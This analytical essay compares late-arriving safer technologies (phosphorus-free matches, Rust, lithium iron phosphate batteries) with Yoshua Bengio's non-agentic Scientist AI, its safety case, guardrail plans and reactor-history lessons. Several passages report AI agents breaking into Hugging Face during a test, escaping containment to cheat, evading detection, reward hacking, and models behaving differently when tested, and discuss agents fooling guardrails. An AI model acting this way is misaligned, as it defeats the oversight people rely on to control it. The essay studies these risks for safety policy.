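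Governments first tried to make the dangerous match safer to produce. They required ventilation, dental inspections, separate washrooms and limits on working hours, which reduced cases without ending them. Ward reports that about 1,100 people worked in Sweden's phosphorus-match factories in 1901–05 and 27 developed the disease, followed by 15 cases in the next five years and six in the five after that. Denmark banned white phosphorus from its match factories in 1874 and had no cases over the following 35 years.

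France developed a harmless match that would strike anywhere in the 1890s. The French state had a monopoly on matches, so it had to compensate poisoned workers out of its own profits. Its chemists found that phosphorus sesquisulphide could replace poisonous white phosphorus, which France banned in 1897.

Private manufacturers had less reason to change. In 1909 John Andrews, secretary of the American Association for Labor Legislation, investigated 15 of the 16 American match factories. His report appeared in the same government bulletin as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Canadian Industrial Disputes Act* (1910). About 65 per cent of the 3,591 workers were exposed to phosphorus, including 95 per cent of the women and 83 per cent of the children under 16. One company had already sold thousands of boxes of harmless strike-anywhere matches, which cost less than 5 per cent more to make and needed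 no expensive new equipment. But customers knew nothing of the disease phosphorus caused and didn't ask for the safer matches, so the company went back to white phosphorus.

White phosphorus matches survived because they were slightly cheaper and the harm fell on workers instead of buyers. Increasing returns had little to do with it, since the harmless match worked well and a factory could start making it without a long period of learning. The case is therefore weak evidence for premise 1, but it shows that a small price difference can keep a dangerous product on sale when its customers don't suffer from it.

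Sympathetic customers weren't enough to change the market. In 1891 the Salvation Army opened a factory in East London that made matches with red phosphorus and paid about twice the usual wage. Bryant & May, the large manufacturer nearby, bought it about ten years later. Bryant & May had meanwhile been hiding the disease. According to a newspaper report reproduced by The National Archives, an inquest into one worker's death led to the discovery of 17 cases that the company hadn't reported. In 1901 the company announced that it would stop using white phosphorus, seven years before Parliament banned it.

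International trade made it harder for any one country to ban white phosphorus matches. Belgian manufacturers said in 1895 that they would welcome a ban as soon as other countries adopted one. Sweden banned the sale of the matches at home but let its factories export them. The Berne Convention of 1906 dealt with this by committing all its members to ban their manufacture, import and sale. Seven European countries signed at first, and Britain joined after passing a ban that took effect in 1910. The treaty register in Verdragenbank's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* shows that Australia joined in 1919 and China in 1923.

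The United States didn't join. Many in Congress doubted that it had the power to ban manufacturing within a state, so it taxed white phosphorus matches instead. From July 1913 the tax was two cents per hundred matches, which made them far too expensive to sell. Congress banned imports from the same date and exports a year later. The Diamond Match Company, which held the American patent on the harmless compound, let its competitors use it. A tax had already worked in Russia, which doubled its tax on white phosphorus matches in 1905. A year later only one Russian match in fifty contained white phosphorus.

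The American law covered only matches. When Ward's bureau investigated fireworks in 1925, three of the country's 57 manufacturers were still using white phosphorus, and 14 of their workers had developed the disease, two of them fatally. One manufacturer said he wanted a federal ban but wouldn't stop until his competitors did, the same position match manufacturers had been in sixteen years earlier.

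### Memory errors in C and C++

C dates from the early 1970s and C++ from the 1980s. Both languages give programmers direct control over a computer's memory, which makes programs fast but allows dangerous mistakes. If a program reserves space for a name of 16 characters and copies in 40 without checking the length, the extra 24 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, an error called a buffer overflow. The overwritten memory may include the address of the instruction the program will run next. An attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can take control of the program.

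Another common mistake is to keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. By then a different part of the program may have stored something else there, so the program reads or changes the wrong data.

Memory-safe languages prevent both mistakes. Java, released in the 1990s, checks that each access falls within the space reserved for it. It also has a garbage collector, a background process that frees memory only when nothing refers to it. Garbage collection uses extra memory and time and can cause pauses, which is a serious drawback in the lower layers of an operating system. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, has no garbage collector. Its compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a runnable program, tracks which part of the code owns each piece of data and rejects code that might use the data after it has been freed. Because most of this checking happens before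 the program runs, Rust programs can be about as fast as C++ programs.

Memory errors have caused about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixes each year, and a similar share of the serious ones in Google's Chrome browser. Memory errors also tend to be more severe than other flaws and easier to exploit remotely, according to the security company blog ThreatDown.

Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code in 2019. The 2019 and 2024 counts below come from The Hacker News (2025), and the matching percentages come from The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. The 2025 figure comes from *Rust in Android*, which Google engineer Vander Stoep (2025) published in November of that year.

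| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | Fewer than 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Under 20% |

### Why Google could leave the old code alone

Google didn't try to rewrite all of Android's many millions of lines of C and C++. It relied on old code becoming safer as people find and fix its flaws, which leaves most of the danger in new code.

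Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers add 100 hidden flaws to a system every year and that people find and fix a quarter of its flaws each year. The number of flaws settles at 400 just before each year's repairs, and people find 100 of them. If new code then becomes free of these flaws, people find 75 in the first year, 56 in the second and 24 in the fifth, even though nobody has rewritten any old code.

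Android's count also fell by more than three-quarters in five years, but the example is too simple to explain the whole drop. Google's engineers added much more C++ than Rust until 2022, and about as much in 2024. If half the new code in the example had stayed unsafe, the yearly count would have settled at 50 instead of heading towards zero. New code in Java and Kotlin, better testing and other defences probably contributed to Android's improvement.

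Rust itself has a very good record so far. Vander Stoep reports one memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Android's Rust code, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. Engineers caught the Rust flaw before release. One flaw is a tiny sample, but even five would give a rate a thousand times lower than that of C and C++. The comparison may somewhat overstate Rust's advantage, since people have had longer to search the old code. The flaw was in a section marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers do things that the compiler can't check. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is marked this way.

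Google also found that Rust saved work. Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Vander Stoep compared changes by overlapping groups of developers, but teams chose which projects to write in Rust, so some of the difference may come from the kind of software. The gap in review time widened between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because the team had become more experienced, in which case Rust was benefiting from use as C++ had earlier.

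Rust appeared when C was more than forty years old, which is extremely late by ordinary measures. It could still enter the market because Rust and C code can call each other. A team can therefore write one new component in Rust without touching the rest, whereas a railway can't change its gauge piece by piece. Google also owned the code, paid for the repairs and could order the change itself, so it didn't have to wait for competitors.

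The main cause, in Cowan and Hulten's terms, was a technological breakthrough. Regulation has played little part, although American security agencies have urged software companies to publish plans for moving away from unsafe languages. Much software outside Android still depends on C and C++, and few of its owners have Google's resources.

### Lithium iron phosphate batteries

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium between two electrodes through a flammable liquid. If damage or an internal short circuit overheats the cell, the heat sets off chemical reactions that release more heat, which speeds up the reactions. This process, called thermal runaway, can spread from cell to cell until the whole battery burns.

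The material of the positive electrode, the cathode, strongly affects how violent this gets. Most long-range electric cars have used cathodes of nickel mixed with other metals, usually cobalt and manganese. When such a cathode overheats, often at around 200°C, its crystal structure breaks down and releases oxygen, which helps the liquid burn even inside a sealed cell. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cathodes break down at a higher temperature and give off much less heat, because strong bonds to phosphorus hold the oxygen in place. In one set of laboratory tests on small cells, LFP cells peaked at about 400°C and nickel-based ones at nearly 700°C.

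The liquid electrolyte in an LFP cell can still burn, and an overheated cell can release gas that explodes if it collects in a closed space, so LFP isn't inherently safe against fire in the strict sense. But a failing LFP cell is less likely to trigger failures in neighbouring cells.

John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas described lithium iron phosphate (LFP) as a cathode material in 1997, six years after Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries with cobalt cathodes for portable electronics. LFP conducts electricity poorly, and companies needed several years to overcome this with very small particles and carbon coatings. Chinese manufacturers were using it in buses and cars by around 2010, so it was available when the modern market for electric cars began.

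LFP's lasting disadvantage was weight. A kilogram of LFP cathode delivers about 160 ampere-hours at 3.4 volts, or roughly 540 watt-hours. A kilogram of nickel-rich cathode delivers about 190 ampere-hours at 3.8 volts, or roughly 720 watt-hours. A car with LFP therefore has about a quarter less energy for the same weight of cathode.

Chinese policy made this disadvantage matter more. From 2017 the government gave larger subsidies to cars whose batteries stored more energy per kilogram. LFP's share of batteries fitted in Chinese vehicles fell from about 70 per cent in 2016 to about a third in 2019. Cowan and Hulten list regulation as a way out of lock-in, but here a rule meant to increase driving range pushed manufacturers towards the chemistry that burns more readily.

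The decline soon reversed. The government cut its subsidies sharply in 2019. Cobalt and nickel had also become expensive at times, while iron and phosphate are cheap. Chinese manufacturers learned to pack cells into the battery case without grouping them into modules first, which left more room for cells and recovered some of the lost range. BYD's version, the Blade battery, appeared in 2020, and Tesla began putting LFP cells in some of its Chinese-built cars that year. These changes came so close together that we can't tell how much of the recovery each one caused.

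Buses and grid batteries also helped LFP, because extra weight matters less there. They kept LFP factories busy while car manufacturers preferred nickel, and gave engineers a reason to keep improving the cells. These markets are close to the kind of niche Cowan and Kline recommend.

LFP had regained more than half of the Chinese market for vehicle batteries by 2021 and held about four-fifths by 2025. The International Energy Agency put LFP's share of the world market for electric-car batteries at nearly half in 2024, and it has probably passed half since. In 2024 its share was about a tenth in the European Union and smaller in the United States, where tariffs raised the price of Chinese cells and the established Korean suppliers had specialized in nickel-based cells.

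Price explains the recovery better than safety does. LFP batteries cost about 30 per cent less per unit of energy stored. BYD advertised safety with a film of a nail piercing a Blade cell without starting a fire, but manufacturers already knew that LFP was stable when its share was falling. Safety rules may matter more from now on. Since July 2026, China has required that batteries in new car models not catch fire or explode when one cell goes into thermal runaway.

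It was also easier for LFP to return than it would be for a molten-salt reactor, which can't use a light-water fuel factory. LFP cells have the same kind of negative electrode and liquid electrolyte as nickel-based cells and are made with much of the same machinery, so experience with one carries over to the other.

The wider market for electric cars fits Cowan and Hulten's forecast fairly well. In 1996 they doubted there would be a rapid move away from petrol engines but thought regulation could create enough niches for electric cars to become visible. Electric and plug-in hybrid cars made up more than a fifth of new car sales worldwide in 2024, after years of subsidies and emissions rules.

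### Comparing the three cases

| | Matches | Programming languages | Car batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was the safer option ready? | Safety matches by the 1850s; a harmless strike-anywhere match in the late 1890s | Java in the 1990s; Rust, which suits operating systems, in 2015 | In the laboratory in 1997; in vehicles by about 2010 |
| What did it cost the buyer? | Under 5% more to make for strike-anywhere matches; safety matches also needed their box | Training and new tools at first, then less time on review and repairs | Shorter range, but now a lower price |
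| Who bore the harm? | Factory workers, many of them women and children | Users, while software companies paid for repairs | Owners, passengers and people nearby |
| What changed the outcome? | National bans, the Berne Convention and taxes | A language as fast as C++ that works alongside old code | Lower cost, better packing, niche markets and smaller subsidies for range |

Safety alone didn't lead companies to adopt any of these designs. Rust and LFP batteries spread when they became cheaper or more convenient for companies to use. The harmless match never gained such an advantage, and it needed laws that applied to all competitors at once.

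These three cases can't show how often a late but safer design catches up. They are well documented partly because the safer product made large gains, and a safer product that failed early may have left no record. Even if three cases had been drawn at random and all three had succeeded, the true success rate could still be as low as 37 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

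## Scientist AI: a non-agentic design competing with agents already in use

Like Rust and LFP batteries, a non-agentic AI would probably have to offer companies something besides safety before they would switch from the AI agents they already use. The best-developed proposal for such an AI comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind today's AI. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, to build it.

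### Explaining the world without acting in it

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the danger of AI agents to how companies train them. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, including writing by people who deceive others or protect themselves. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving answers that people like or for completing tasks. Either step can give the system goals that nobody chose.

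The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. In an invented example, a patient's symptoms suggest a 70 per cent chance of an infection and a 30 per cent chance of a drug reaction. If 90 per cent of patients with the infection recover after an antibiotic, and 10 per cent of those with the reaction do, the system would put this patient's chance of recovery after the antibiotic at 66 per cent. It wouldn't prescribe the antibiotic or have the patient's recovery as a goal.

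Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses for Scientist AI. Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses and choose experiments. Companies could use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Researchers could use it instead of untrusted agents to help design more capable AI safely.

They also claimed that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and the extra power should bring the system closer to it.

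### The safety case of July 2026

LawZero announced a mathematical version of the argument on 2 July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, deal only with the part of the system that gives probabilities, which they call the Predictor. Its training would work as follows:

1. Software relabels the training text. If a Flat Earth Society web page states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the Predictor learns that the page made this claim in 2025. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts.
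2. For every claim, the Predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true, as one possible explanation of why somebody made it.
3. Training moves the Predictor's probabilities towards those that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions.
4. Training never favours a Predictor because of the effects its answers have on the world. Developers may record those effects, but only as data for a later training run.

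A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would increase the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

Training starts from random settings and never quite reaches the ideal, so it might by accident produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in just the ways that let a harmful plan through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of the harm by more than a set limit. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their predictions are from the ideal, and prove that

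*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over all bands can't be higher. The theorem doesn't show whether *C* and *R* are small, which is the difficult question.

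The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 critical replies, all of which the guardrail wrongly approves. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

They point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the tiny number depends entirely on that assumption. A single misunderstanding of how manipulation works could cause the same mistake in all 10,000 replies, much as one flood disabled most of the generators at Fukushima. If one Predictor in 100,000 had such a misunderstanding, *R* would be at least one in 100,000. An appendix to the safety case acknowledges that dangerous Predictors would be less rare if harmful errors were correlated with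 the most common ways Predictors differ.

The argument for a small *C* is that no training signal rewards harm, so training doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors. This is an advantage over rewarding an agent for results, but training could still favour dangerous Predictors indirectly. Measuring this would require knowing how common they were among accurate Predictors before training, which is hard to find out because networks with random settings almost never predict well.

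| Condition | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Software correctly separates facts from claims | A list of requirements, but no finished method |
| Training ignores the effects of the Predictor's answers | A design rule that outsiders would find hard to check |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of accuracy | A geometric argument; tests could refute it but not confirm it |
| Training doesn't make them much more common | A plausibility argument, with tests proposed |
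| The ideal Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail | An assumption |

The last condition matters because the guardrail checks each answer separately, and small risks can add up over many answers. If each answer raised the odds of a harm by 5 per cent and the effects multiplied, 100 answers would raise its probability from one in 1,000 to about 12 per cent. The ideal Predictor could also miss a hazard that its data didn't reveal. This wouldn't count as a failure under the theorem, which measures harm by the ideal Predictor's own estimates.

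The safety case also leaves out deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, groups of interacting Predictors, and agents that developers build on top of a Predictor. It gives good reasons to think that this kind of training would produce fewer hidden goals than current methods do, but it can't yet quantify the remaining risk.

### What LawZero has built

The safety case reports no experiments. The accompanying announcement, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes tests of the assumptions as future work. One proposed test is to reword or translate a question and see whether the answer changes. Another is to check whether the Predictor treats "someone claimed this" differently from "this is true" in subjects where it has seen few established facts.

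Bengio described two lines of experiments in an interview recorded in April 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026). LawZero would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. It would also retrain existing models whose weights are public. Retraining could quickly show whether a model becomes more honest without becoming less capable, but the retrained models would lack the mathematical guarantees, which apply only to a system trained the new way from the start.

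LawZero began with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). By the spring of 2026 it had raised about $35 million from donors and hoped to raise hundreds of millions with government help. In July it had roughly 40 staff and aimed to reach 100 within a year, as Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources that month. LawZero's first product is meant to be a guardrail for other companies' models.

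Bengio has become more confident about the design but also more worried about time. In January 2026 he was increasingly sure that it could work within a reasonable time, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). In April he said that the next year or two would need a lot of engineering. He raised the possibility that the work might not come fast enough, and said that there was no guarantee, but that the stakes made it irrational not to try.

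Then, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Bengio later told CBS News, in *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that he now expected things to go wrong sooner than he had before the break-in. LawZero had therefore shifted its research towards goals that could have an effect earlier. It now aimed to show that another way of training AI could avoid reward hacking, in which a system cheats to earn its reward instead of doing the task.

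### The agents' head start

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of all firms reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

The agents are also improving quickly. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in 2026. Sixteen hours is about the longest length that METR can reliably measure with its tasks.

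Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters. At that rate, the company takes in the equivalent of LawZero's entire $35 million about every five hours, though not all of its revenue comes from agents.

Bengio expects Scientist AI to use the same kinds of neural network as today's models and much of the same training text. The main changes are to the format of the text and to what training rewards. But a version that kept the guarantees couldn't start from an existing language model, so someone would have to pay to train it from scratch. At the scale of the leading models, that would cost billions of dollars.

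Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Bengio why the leading companies weren't investing in a design that might be more capable as well as safer. Bengio said they didn't really understand it, since he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also thought fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might have more reason to gamble on a different design. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named a company that might do so.

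### Why tools become agents

Even a successful Scientist AI might not stay non-agentic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that users and developers will turn predictive tools into agents because agents perform better. He reasons that when a tool only gives advice, a person has to read it, decide and act, so a competitor who lets the system act directly will be faster and cheaper. He also argues that a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and which problem to spend more computing time on should learn more than one that passively receives its data.

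Google's data centres show how the economic part can work. In 2016, staff adjusted the cooling using an AI system's recommendations. By 2018, Google let the system change the settings itself, within safety limits, partly because carrying out the recommendations took staff too much effort. The system still predicted the effects of possible settings. Adding a rule that picked the settings with the best predicted result, and permission to apply them, was enough to turn the predictor into an agent.

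Anybody with access to a good Predictor could do the same by asking how likely each of many actions was to achieve their goal, then carrying out the best one. In June 2025 Bengio argued that the world didn't need agents to benefit from AI, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. By April 2026 he accepted that the world was demanding agents, and he planned to build one from the Predictor. It would use the Predictor to estimate how likely an action was to achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety goal.

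This answers the economic part of Branwen's argument well, because it would give customers the agents they want. It also gives up much of the safety that came from having no agent. Bengio says the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for the new agent, but the July safety case doesn't cover it.

An agent's search for effective actions also makes the Predictor's mistakes more dangerous. If the agent considered 10,000 harmful actions and the Predictor wrongly rated one in 1,000 as safe, ten would pass the safety check. The agent would be likely to choose one of those ten if harmful shortcuts tend to work well. A person who asked about a single harmful action would have only a one-in-1,000 chance of being told it was safe.

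Bengio's answer to the part about intelligence is less complete. He and his colleagues proposed in 2025 that a non-agentic system could use its probabilities to design experiments, without learning through trial and reward, which would recover some of the benefit of choosing what to learn. Bengio also expects a model that understands causes to cope better with unfamiliar situations. But developers have made rapid progress by rewarding models for solving problems with checkable answers. On one test of real software tasks, the best score rose from 2 per cent to about 72 per cent during 2024. A Scientist AI could learn from checked answers as data, but LawZero's rules forbid training the Predictor on the consequences of its own deployed answers. Comparing small models of both kinds would provide the first real evidence of how much this restriction reduces capability.

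Bengio's near-term plan, the guardrail, avoids some of these difficulties because companies could add it to the agents they already sell. But TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that he told The Guardian a guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. LawZero would therefore have to match the agents' capabilities even if it never tried to replace them. Retraining an existing model is the fastest way to do that, but it loses the guarantees that set LawZero's design apart.

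## Which lessons from reactors apply to non-agentic AI

Writers often compare AI with nuclear technology but seldom look at the choice between reactor designs. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorts them into four themes, none of which is why one reactor design beat another. The themes are the early development of the technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

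Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) compare AI development to the history of reactor safety in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They write that the first reactors had inherent weaknesses, that engineers added safety devices to contain them, and that disasters such as Chernobyl then prompted research into reactors that were safe by design. They think AI companies, which train a capable model first and try to give it good values afterwards, are still adding safety devices. They consider this order a historical accident that arose because early models were so limited that developers concentrated on making them more powerful.

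Their nuclear history is oversimplified. The AVR's operators had shown in 1970 that a small core could survive without its blowers, and the EBR-II tests took place weeks before Chernobyl. Their remedy is also nearly the opposite of Scientist AI, although both are meant to make AI safe by design. They would rewrite training text as the experiences of a single "I", so that a model acquires a stable identity and values together with its knowledge, whereas Bengio wants a predictor with no goals.

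Neither work addresses whether an established kind of AI could keep a safer one from being adopted, so the four-premise argument is best treated as reasoning from the reactor cases rather than the position of a known group.

### Where AI gets increasing returns

Lindberg, in Nuclear Engineering International, lists four things that strengthen a technology's lead: large fixed costs, learning, coordination between users, and expectations about which technology will win. AI agents benefit from all four. Revenue from today's agents pays for the computing power to train the next ones. Developers learn from usage records where agents fail. Programmers build tools around them, and a firm that expects agents to keep improving has a reason to reorganize its work around them.

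Hardware can add to a dominant design's lead. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better. Chip designers then improve their products for the winner. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, adds that a common type of model also influences industry standards, teaching and research priorities.

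AI may also have a source of increasing returns that light-water reactors lacked, because companies use coding agents to help build their next agents. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) warns that AI could speed up research within existing frameworks and so make those frameworks harder to abandon. The warning is about science in general, but AI research is an obvious example.

An early lead, however, hasn't protected any one company's model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports figures from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by mid-2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

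But customers can be free to change sellers and still be locked in to one kind of system. In the 1960s an American utility could choose between General Electric and Westinghouse, but their fierce competition didn't help gas-graphite reactors because both companies sold light-water reactors. The companies that trade places on Epoch's index all sell large language models, trained first to imitate text and then with rewards. A customer can switch between them in an afternoon, but switching brings the customer no closer to a non-agentic AI.

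A change of training method can still spread quickly. The first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the top score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. OpenAI had the first record-setting reasoning models, and Google DeepMind had one by March 2025. This is good evidence that AI companies will adopt a new method within months if it improves results, but it is no evidence that they would adopt one for safety. Reasoning models also rely more on reinforcement learning, one of the two steps that Bengio blames for hidden goals.

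Scientist AI could use the same chips as agents, along with similar networks and text. Existing models could even help prepare its training data, as Aydin and colleagues suggest for their own proposal. Molten-salt reactors got much less help from the light-water industry. But Scientist AI would lack the agents' revenue, and its developers would not be free to reward it for whatever worked with customers. Premise 1 therefore holds for AI, but the barrier is mainly money and results rather than incompatible equipment.

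### A safety case on paper

Isegoria's *The tools of the academic-reactor designer are a piece of paper* (2023) reproduces a 1953 text in which Rickover distinguished "academic" reactors from practical ones. He described an academic reactor as simple, small, cheap, quick to build and in need of very little development, but still under study, whereas a practical reactor is already being built and is behind schedule.

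Scientist AI closely resembles the academic reactor in Rickover's joke. According to 80,000 Hours, Bengio argues that it need not cost more than current models, that developers could build it step by step, and that it might be more capable as well as more honest. Nobody has built one at the scale of the leading models. The resemblance is a reason to discount the claims about cost and ease, but it doesn't refute the design, since the pressurized water reactor was also once an idea on paper.

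The July 2026 safety case offers weaker evidence than PIUS had even before its test loop. PIUS's designers could calculate the force driving its cooling water from published densities, whereas nobody has measured the two quantities on which LawZero's theorem depends. LawZero's planned comparisons of small models would correspond roughly to ASEA-ATOM's electrically heated test loop. The counterpart of the EBR-II tests would be asking a full-sized Predictor questions where a false answer would let a harmful plan through, and checking whether its probabilities moved away from the truth.

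Such a test would prove less than the one in Idaho. Sodium expands by the same amount in a test as in normal operation, but Bengio says that the leading AI models can often tell when they are being tested and behave differently. A Predictor without goals would have no reason to do this, but testers couldn't assume it had no goals, because that is what they would be trying to find out.

In the IAEA's terms, training a system without goals is an attempt at inherent safety against one hazard. It would not strictly qualify, because inherent safety requires the hazard to be absent and the theorem offers only a low probability of it. The guardrail is closer to active safety, since it has to recognize and block each dangerous answer. LawZero also says that separate code, which people could inspect, would run any searches or tools. The complete system would combine several kinds of protection, as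 reactors do.

The case against the incumbent design is stronger for AI than it was for reactors. Utilities settled on light water before any large commercial plant had suffered a serious accident, whereas AI companies already have warnings. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated cyber attacks that nobody had asked for. These incidents show that Scientist AI is aimed at a real hazard, but not that it would remove that hazard, so premise 2 remains unproven.

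### How a non-agentic design could lose

Reactor designs lost in several distinct ways, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI.

| How the design lost | Reactor example | What it would look like for Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| A sponsor chose something else | Molten salt, when the government backed the sodium breeder | Governments and donors pay only to make agents safer |
| The sponsor cancelled it after a successful test | The Integral Fast Reactor | Small models work well, but nobody pays for a large one |
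| The first full-sized version ran badly | Fort St. Vrain | An early guardrail blocks too much useful work |
| The incumbent adopted its main idea | Passive cooling in the AP1000 | AI companies add a predictor to their agents |

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) put only two papers in its category for alternative kinds of AI that might be fundamentally safer. As with molten salt reactors, it is unclear whether researchers neglected these approaches because rival methods were already ahead or because they thought the approaches wouldn't work.

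No single official can end work on non-agentic AI as Shaw's division did with molten salt, because several governments, companies and donors could each fund it. Far fewer could pay the billions needed for a model at the largest scale. Bengio suggests that middle powers such as Canada, Britain and Australia could specialise in safety and overtake the leading companies. Canada did something similar with the CANDU, which succeeded at home but sold poorly abroad. A national programme could sustain work on Scientist AI in the same way. Building CANDUs meant that Canadians did not have to live near light-water reactors, but a Canadian AI programme would give them little protection from agents running elsewhere.

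A safer design can still be cancelled after good early results. The Integral Fast Reactor passed its safety tests but was cancelled over cost and weapons proliferation, which those tests hadn't addressed. If small versions of Scientist AI prove more honest, companies could still argue that this is little evidence of how well large versions would perform. LawZero would therefore need to measure capability and cost in the same experiments that test honesty.

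A good design could also fail because it works poorly in operation. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which would do serious harm (these numbers are invented). A guardrail that catches nine of the ten but also blocks one harmless action in 100 would stop about 10,000 harmless actions a day. Staff would soon ignore it or loosen its limits. There was the same worry that the PIUS reactor would shut down needlessly.

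AI companies will most likely add safety ideas from non-agentic AI to their existing agents, since this requires the least change. It might also improve safety the most in the short run, as the AP1000 did by adding passive cooling that lasts for days to a light-water reactor that utilities would accept.

### What a guardrail would leave unsolved

An agent behind a guardrail keeps any goals that its training gave it, just as the AP1000 still has a compact core in a high-pressure vessel. Somebody could also remove the guardrail, as Bengio accepts. His mathematics doesn't protect against people using AI to seize power, which he said in the 80,000 Hours interview now seemed to him probably a more likely catastrophe than an unintended loss of control.

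Another problem is that an agent and its guardrail can make the same mistakes. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) takes from nuclear safety the principle that layers of protection should differ in design, so that one fault doesn't defeat them all. A company that made its guardrail by retraining the model inside its agent would break this rule. Bengio's longer-term plan also uses one model as both agent and guardrail, answering different questions in each role. His reason is that an agent trained separately might learn to fool its guardrail, while one trained together with it would not be competing against it. That is a fair answer to deliberate deception, but it makes accidental errors worse, because the same misunderstanding could lead the model to both suggest a harmful action and approve it.

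A guardrail may also encourage companies to use agents more. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the total risk because developers then release less mature systems sooner. If a guardrail halved the harm expected from each task but led a company to give its agents three times as many tasks, the total expected harm would rise by half. Regulators would therefore have to watch how much companies use agents as well as how safe each use is, though this isn't a reason to do without guardrails.

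### Differences between AI and reactors

Hatz found that writers who compare the two fields regularly mention the speed of AI's progress, its intangible software, the leading role of private companies, and the lack of agreement about its risks. Four differences matter most for the choice of design, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

AI development cycles last months, while a new reactor takes a decade or more. In one respect, this makes lock-in easier to escape, because companies replace their leading models several times a year and can change the design each time, whereas a light-water plant can run for sixty years. But fast progress also makes it harder for a latecomer that starts far behind to catch up. On Epoch's index, two years of recent progress is 28 points. A Scientist AI that began 28 points behind the agents would have to improve twice as fast as they do to catch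 up in two years. A guardrail faces the same problem, since it has to keep up with the agent it checks.

A country that wants a hundred reactors has to build each one, but the model from one successful training run can be copied for customers everywhere. Easy copying favours a new design, which would need one very expensive success rather than a long series of orders. It also makes the old design harder to retire, because regulators can close every plant of a dangerous type but couldn't recall every copy of an agent. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex plants, while AI models spread easily once their developers release the weights, the numbers that define a trained model.

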